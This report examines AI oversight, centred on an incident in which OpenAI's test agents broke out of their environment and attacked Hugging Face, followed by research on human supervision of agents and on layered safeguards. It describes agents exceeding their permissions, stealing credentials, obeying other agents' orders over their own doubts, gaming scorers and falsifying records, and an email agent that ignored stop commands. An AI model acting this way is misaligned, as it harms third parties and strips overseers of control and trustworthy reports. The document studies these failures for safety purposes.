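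By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, messaging platform and internal network. They could have done much more damage, because one agent had a key that would have let it delete or restart running machines. That agent decided on ethical grounds not to do either, but it kept investigating Hugging Face's systems.

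The attack weakened before anyone at OpenAI knew about it, so this cannot have been a deliberate response by OpenAI. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

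About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 (58%) joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, the share was over 90%. The overall share is lower, probably because it includes agents that had already finished. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. An agent that found the board was therefore very likely to join the attack if it was still running, but this does not mean that any given agent was likely to attack somebody.

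### Agents that took orders from other agents

No person directed the attack, but agents gave one another many orders. The most active early coordinator took over its project from an agent that had the same task but much less budget left. That agent sent it a file of notes, and the coordinator then assigned work to hundreds of other agents. Wijk and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator. Different agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

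Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In one case, an agent urged another to try an experiment that might crash it permanently. The second agent agreed and said it would report the result, but it never did. Within minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. In another case, a reluctant agent was pressured to keep its promise to sacrifice its run, because the information could "save hundreds".

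Orders from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. According to OpenAI, one agent recognised that its task did not cover running code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

OpenAI's training may partly explain this. The company had trained its models to work with other agents through an official task-sharing tool, and it thinks they extended the habit to agents with unrelated tasks. Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions is an obvious remedy, and OpenAI says it is working on one. A developer might also give each agent a reliable way to check who has authority over it. The agents had tried something similar by cryptographically signing important messages. But a signature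 showed only that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

Agents sometimes refused. A few saw what was happening on the message board and left. One suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the others to consent. Another vetoed the email because it would be unwanted contact outside the test, and the first agent obeyed. But these objections rarely limited the attack. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

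No agent told a person, and the investigators' search found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. One observed that it had no user to notify, and others decided that reporting was not part of their task. In Francesca Gomez's experiments, giving agents a reliable way to report concerns nearly eliminated blackmail. Nobody has shown that this would have worked here, but OpenAI had apparently not given the agents an easy way to say that a task was broken or that other agents were misbehaving.

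### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company closed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

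Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose system it was. The incident looked like misuse, and the company supposed that somebody had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an openly available model without restrictions. It had no good way to tell from its own logs that nobody had ordered the attack, and its first task would have been the same either way.

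Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models. Their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face recommends that companies prepare a model they can run themselves before they need it, but does not conclude that the filters are a mistake.

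Hugging Face later published a more detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for almost four and a half days. One human hacker could hardly have kept up that pace, though a criminal using similar agents could have.

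### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. A separate attack on OpenAI itself led to the discovery. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. At 12:03 UTC, a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity.

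According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords and other stored secrets and gained control of one of the underlying computers. They also solved the hacking challenge they had been assigned, three minutes before the shutdown began.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

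The agents caused several separate breaches between May and July, and people discovered them in different ways.

| Breach | Trigger | Harm | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access during training, May | Files that agents needed were missing or out of reach | Agents used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials to create files and programs there | An OpenAI team saw some of the activity in late May |
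| Control of OpenAI's package service, 26 June to 4 July | ExploitGym tasks | The service failed | A security tool on 27 June; responders found the full break-in on 5 July |
| A customer's test application on Modal, from 9 July | A search for solutions to ExploitGym tasks | Agents controlled the application and launched attacks from it | Hugging Face, which contacted Modal on 13 July |
| A user's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name, 9 to 13 July | A need for somewhere to keep files | Agents stored stolen material there; OpenAI found no wider damage | OpenAI, during its investigation after 19 July |
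| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | A search for information about the scorer | Agents copied private data and code and took credentials | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July |
| OpenAI's research computers, 19 July | ExploitGym tasks | Agents gained administrator access and read stored secrets | OpenAI's security tool, the same day |

OpenAI's alerts came from activity on its own network, and it had no equivalent warning of what its agents were doing to other companies. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned of the attack until Hugging Face traced it back to OpenAI. The server name would have helped Hugging Face do this. In other tests, outsiders have sometimes been the first to notice. When Trajectory Labs' agents attacked Epoch AI's website in October, Epoch's staff noticed before Trajectory Labs did.

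### What better monitoring would have caught

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had been discussing their plans on the message board since 8 July, more than two days before they obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face. They also wrote openly in their chains of thought about cheating and exceeding their permissions. When they tried to deceive, they nearly always targeted automatic scorers or security checks rather than people.

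But the claim is about a newer system than the one OpenAI had in July. The company improved its monitors after studying this incident, then tested them on records of the same incident. Monitors that do well on events their designers have studied may still miss an unfamiliar one. The people who received the alert of 27 June identified the message board but let the run continue, so an earlier warning would have helped only if OpenAI had also given its staff a rule for stopping the agents.

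OpenAI also reports experiments with the safeguards it had left out. Agents with the same instructions and software as customers' agents were less than one-hundredth as likely to break into systems outside their task. The review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary, and METR and Redwood's investigators did not assess the safeguards. If the results are confirmed, they are reassuring about customers' agents, but they also make the decision to run agents without these protections look more harmful. OpenAI could have kept the filters off to measure hacking ability and still monitored the agents' reasoning.

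### Who started the attack

People at OpenAI made all the enabling decisions. They built a persistent model, unintentionally gave it impossible tasks, removed safeguards, and connected the agents to a shared service. They also let the run continue on 27 June and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. These last two decisions are easier to criticise because OpenAI already had evidence by then that agents were breaking out of their tests.

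OpenAI did not instruct the agents to carry out this attack. It told them to attack only a particular program in each task, and only through a particular weakness. That instruction may still have made the attack more likely, because it had the agents hacking from the start. But the agents in May gained forbidden internet access during training tasks that involved no hacking, so the earlier, milder breaches did not require a hacking assignment.

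The instructions to attack Hugging Face came from other agents. If an army officer orders an illegal killing, investigators can ask who gave the officer that authority. Asking the same question here would lead them to an agent that had made itself the coordinator. If its message counted as a human instruction, nearly anything an agent does would count as ordered by a person.

Neither report gives any sign that anyone wanted to harm Hugging Face. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, said that under the law "it's not enough that you hack a website"; you have to do it knowingly. The court in the Morris worm case likewise required an intent to enter the computers, and OpenAI does not seem to have intended even that. This lack of intent might protect the company from a criminal hacking charge, but it would not settle whether the company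 was careless.

No human gave final authorisation either. The agent that waited for permission got it from another agent. The staff on call on 27 June passed up a chance to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not approve it, because nobody had asked them to. The incident therefore fits the American agencies' definition of a control incident.

In this incident, agents harmed Hugging Face although no person had ordered, wanted or approved the harm. It was not a catastrophe, since nobody was injured and the company recovered, but it disproves the claim that AI agents do serious harm only when a person tells them to.

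### What the investigators could and could not examine

Wijk and colleagues had much more access than outside researchers usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, questioned nine of its researchers and read the agents' unedited chains of thought. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

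OpenAI chose the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training runs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent such embarrassing facts, but outsiders cannot tell whether it omitted others.

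The investigators could not run the main model themselves, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, and they could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

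There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to search and summarise it. They caught it making mistakes and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied but were not confident that they would have noticed. At least 7% of the agents had also falsified parts of their own records, though the changes the investigators found were all small and obvious.

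The broad findings are probably sound because they rest on the messages themselves, OpenAI's logs and Hugging Face's separate investigation. Percentages that depend on a model's interpretation of the agents' motives are much less certain.

Public knowledge of such incidents also depends on who chooses to disclose them. The METR and Redwood investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In this case, Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed, so there have probably been more incidents than are publicly known, though it is unclear how many more.

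### Three readings of the incident

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and expects other companies' models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. In the technical report, it also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. Both descriptions can be true if the combination was rare but is likely to become more common. That may be the case, because companies are giving agents longer tasks and more ways to work together, and impossible tasks are hard to avoid in any large test.

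Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more alarmed, though she spoke only for herself. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacking researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within about six months agents may be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. It could recruit newer and more capable models, interfere with the systems meant to detect it, and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same models.

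On 19 July, agents running on one model used material that agents running on another had left behind, which is a small precedent for one part of Cotra's scenario. But the scenario requires several further steps, and the incident gives little evidence about most of them. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and very few showed any interest in deceiving people. When they lost access to Hugging Face, some waited for it to come back. They interfered with one another's work and never achieved their main aim. On deception, Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been more secretive if they had been focused on human investigators. That is possible, but her estimate of how close we are to a takeover is still a matter of judgement.

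Dismissing the later steps as fantasy would also be a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics once said AI would be dangerous only if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that companies then simply bought it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

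Others see mainly a failure of security and management. On this view, OpenAI ran agents designed to be persistent on hacking tasks, connected them to a service that could reach the internet, ignored an alert and then failed to notice a four-day attack. These critics give OpenAI little credit for warning the world about AI, just as they would give a company little credit for warning about a dangerous chemical it had let leak. Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Other AI executives pressed for details too, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*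 (2026).

The facts strongly support this criticism. OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting on the warnings of May and June, without solving any deep problem in AI research. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked somebody. An ordinary program with an accidental internet connection would have done nothing with it. The agents also used previously unknown flaws, so keeping software up to date would not have been enough.

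The security reading and the more alarmed readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. All three of Bengio's conditions for loss of control (goal, capability and environment) were present in July. Critics of OpenAI's security focus on the environment, which the company could have changed within days. Cotra focuses on goals and capabilities, which are harder to fix and will matter more if future agents can escape properly secured environments.

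## Studies of people supervising automated systems

Many plans for controlling AI depend on a person noticing when a system goes wrong and stopping it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff noticed a problem but let the run continue. Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision since the 1940s, and their experiments suggest that people often do it badly even when they are capable and trying hard, so the staff's decision may not have been an isolated mistake.

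### Three ways to supervise

A supervisor can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and stop it if necessary, or review its work afterwards. Only advance approval counts as final authorisation. In the hospital example, a clerk would have had to approve each contract cancellation. A manager following the agent's messages could have stopped it on Friday evening, but only if they looked at the screen at the right time. A manager who read a report on Monday would have been too late to help the patients.

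In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they also supervise agents before the work begins, by limiting what an agent may do and planning the task with it. Developers have to check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes while writing it, such as deleting files. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these checks separately, so little is known about whether people who read code carefully also pay attention to the actions.

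### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a plant because they think human operators are unreliable, but leave the operators whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is taking over when the automatic system fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, so they demand more skill than normal running. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came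 in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can.

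Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warning that people who delegate their work gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. They also suggest that poor supervision could reinforce itself if developers use people's careless approvals to train later models. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other kinds of automation, so it is unclear how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

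### Automation bias and taking back control

Automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that affected the Patriot crews, leads people to miss problems the machine does not report and to follow its advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students on simple simulated flights. All the students had instruments that were always correct, and some also had an automated aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time even though the instruments contradicted it. These figures cover only the aid's failures, so they do not show that people are better off without such aids.

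Steady reliability can make supervision worse. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82%. People who only monitored the system caught nearly all of its failures. A company that buys a dependable agent so that its staff can do other work therefore creates poor conditions for supervising it.

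Most research on taking back control from automated systems has been about cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, so a warning period based on the average would have been too short for some of them. A driver may also take the wheel before understanding the traffic. When Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, the drivers reacted sooner but drove less well.

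### How people supervise AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (from when the agent starts working until it stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene.

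These figures do not show that users were watching for harm. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of the time they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Its data also cover only one company's products, and Claude itself sorted the interruptions into categories.

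By August 2026, users were approving 97% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful review could also produce a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

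Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", software that checks an agent's actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the testers and the software together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the software alone (89.0%).

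Anthropic sells this product and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Developers protecting their own company's database might be more careful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

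Part of the problem lies in the requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do, with some cases involving both. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish, and does not necessarily mean users trust the agent more. It adds that after a refusal, agents often try another way to reach the same goal, which is a problem if the user objected to the goal and not just to one step.

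Reviewing finished work has similar weaknesses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

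Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants readily spotted errors when a failed check pointed to them. On the task immediately after a visible failure, they caught 12 of 24 hidden errors, but when a task with correct code came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional visible failure does not keep people alert for long.

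People seem to examine plans more critically than single commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual requests, though some of those rejections must reflect taste or changed requirements rather than safety. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often when people supervised them through a plan, but plan-based supervision did not help people nearly as much in stopping such actions once they appeared on the screen.

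### How much one person can check

Suppose an agent takes 3,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check each one. The reviewer can check 180 an hour, or 6%. If three of each hour's 3,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer picks actions at random, a reviewer who recognises every harmful action will find one about every five and a half hours, after the agent has taken about 17. A reviewer with the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers will find one about every 41 hours, after more than 120 harmful actions.

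Checking fewer, better-chosen actions helps a great deal. One method is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and require it to ask permission only before acting outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. Another method is to check only irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's February study estimated that these made up 0.8% of the actions it sampled.

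| What people check | Checks per hour | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action of one agent | 3,000 | 20 seconds | 17 |
| One agent's requests after an 84% cut | 480 | 20 seconds | 3 |
| One agent's irreversible actions | 24 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| The irreversible actions of 100 agents | 2,400 | 2 minutes | 80 |

One person can give each of 24 irreversible actions two minutes of thought and have 12 minutes of the hour left. But software has to pick those 24 out of 3,000 actions, and if it misses a tenth of them, two or three irreversible actions an hour will go ahead without a person seeing them. The 0.8% figure is also Claude's own estimate, from a sample in which nearly half the actions were software engineering. The share might be much higher for an agent that sends messages or payments all day. Using a sandbox instead depends on setting it up correctly, which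 OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face attack.

Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. The hospital could have reinstated the cancelled oxygen contract with a phone call on Saturday, but by Sunday the harm was permanent. A system for choosing which actions people check should therefore consider how long they have to undo an action, as well as whether they can undo it at all.

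### The deleted inbox

Even a supervisor who notices a problem at once needs a way to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was testing OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

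A Meta AI director tried repeatedly to stop an OpenClaw agent remotely as it deleted her emails, but it kept going, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In a post quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), she wrote, "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." She called trusting the agent with her full inbox a "rookie mistake".

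The likely cause was context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software compresses earlier material to make room. This compression may have removed the order to wait for approval. Yue had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but said she might have missed one. The account is based mostly on her own posts.

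Yue knew about the risk, noticed the deletions quickly and had full authority over the agent. Her safeguard failed because it was only an instruction to the agent. If the email account had required her confirmation for every deletion, it would not have mattered whether the agent still had that instruction. Her remote commands, too, apparently worked only if the agent obeyed them, whereas shutting it down at the computer did not depend on its obedience.

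A few weeks later, an approval step failed at Meta itself. Futurism reported that an engineer had asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, but another employee believed it was correct and followed it. As a result, for almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta said the employee knew the advice came from a bot and could have checked it.

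### Conditions in which supervision works

Supervisors do much better when they have time. Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process by hand if it could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The maintainer who refused malicious code from an agent in AISI's July test could examine it before deciding whether to accept it. Supervisors also need a source of information that does not share the system's faults. Petrov had ground radars, but the Patriot crews often had no such source.

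Supervisors also do better when they get a clear signal to check. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites built to mislead them, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Participants avoided the tricks more often when supervising in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They avoided the pre-ticked boxes 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when supervising. They nearly always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked them to, such as before placing an order.

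Many participants succeeded by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, even if they hadn't spotted the trick. They reported noticing fewer tricks than when they worked alone. The improvement cannot all be attributed to supervision, because the study compares supervised agents with people working alone, not with unsupervised agents, and Operator was already fairly cautious. But the result suggests that people can prevent harm without fully understanding it, if stopping is easy and they lose little by doing so.

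Stopping an agent in a workplace may cost a lot, so supervisors need to know that they are allowed to do it. Sailors on an aircraft carrier know they have such permission, but OpenAI's on-call staff may not have known. Organisations can also help supervisors maintain their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift or practise in a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue.

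### Intervenability

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Thomas Herrmann (2026) argues that designers should let people temporarily change what a system is doing without shutting it down. He calls this property intervenability. An emergency stop ends the process, but after an intervention the system resumes by itself after a set time or a particular event.

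His main example is a car that parks itself. If young children approach, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the roots of a tree, she can park it herself or tell it to keep a greater distance this time. This requires the car to show her the relevant part of what it is doing, suggest what she can change, and let her change it quickly and undo the change.

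The same idea applies to decisions on paper. If an AI system predicts that a factory pump will fail, the manager can reject the prediction, or test it by keeping a spare ready and letting the old pump run. The manager then learns how far to trust the system. Testing is sensible only if a failed pump would do little damage.

Intervenability makes stepping in less disruptive, so people may do it sooner. In the hospital, a clerk could have suspended all changes to medical supplies for the weekend while the agent went on buying paper and soap. But Herrmann wants people to monitor a system only at particular times or occasions, so something still has to alert them to the right occasion. His examples are also machines that accept correction, whereas an AI agent that only receives a message to pause may ignore it, as Yue's did, or look for a way around it. A pause button for an AI agent therefore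 has to cut off the agent's permissions from outside.

### What Article 14 requires, and Green's objection

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction;
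- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

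Much of this agrees with the research, especially the requirements for authority and a safe halt. The clause on automation bias is weaker, because being aware of the bias may not prevent it. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants that the automatic checks were incomplete, but most of the hidden errors still got through. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules contain little about whether supervisors can realistically meet them.

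Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions, and found two flaws. The evidence suggested that people could not do the supervising the policies expected. The policies also made it easier for governments to justify using faulty or controversial software by pointing to the human supervisor as a safeguard.

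Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that a government agency would have to justify using the software at all and give evidence that its proposed form of supervision works. The public would then review the plan. He was writing before AI agents were common, about software that advises officials on individual cases. His argument seems at least as strong for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, except where the conditions for good supervision hold. Before giving an agent any authority, a hospital could test whether supervision works by adding a few dangerous cancellations to a clerk's list in a simulation and counting how many she refuses.

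## Plans for responding when control fails

If the clerk misses a dangerous cancellation on her list, the patients are safe only if something else catches it. Engineers in hazardous industries therefore install several safeguards and expect each to fail sometimes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers, apply this idea to AI in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four main ways this could happen:

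1. Technical plateau: researchers never learn how to build systems that powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research, perhaps after a serious accident.
3. Alignment: the systems have no goals that lead them to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals.

The estimates cover more than extinction, because "destroy" here also includes a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

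### Multiplying the layers

Safety engineers call this a Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If any one of the four layers works, humanity survives, so the risk is the product of the four chances of failure. Layers that each fail half the time leave a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each fails nine times in ten, the risk is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for five imaginary people:

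| | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

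The calculation is correct only if each figure is the chance that a layer fails when the earlier ones have failed. People may instead multiply estimates of how often each layer fails on its own, which works only if the layers fail independently. Fierce competition between AI companies could weaken all four layers together by increasing funding for faster research, defeating a ban and leaving less time for safety work.

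Suppose there is a 50% chance of fierce competition, and that each layer fails 90% of the time under such competition and 10% of the time otherwise. Each layer still fails half the time overall. But the chance that all four fail is the average of 65.61% and 0.01%, or about 33%, which is more than five times the 6.25% chance if the layers failed independently.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, all ten will fail one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. They compare seven methods of making AI systems safe and find that the cheapest, such as training on human ratings or on another AI system's ratings, share most of their weaknesses. For example, all of these methods could fail if a system learned early in training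 to fake good behaviour. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than experiments.

A mediocre safeguard with different weaknesses can reduce risk more than a good one that shares the weaknesses of existing safeguards. If a company's only safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails whenever the first does leaves the risk at 10%, while adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time cuts it to 3%.

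Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that one working layer would always be enough. In a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, she points out that risk can also build up across many connected systems, as it did in banking before the financial crisis, until a shock brings them down together. A technical plateau would not prevent this, because systems no more powerful than today's could still make institutions fragile. She suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to see how banks would cope with a shock.

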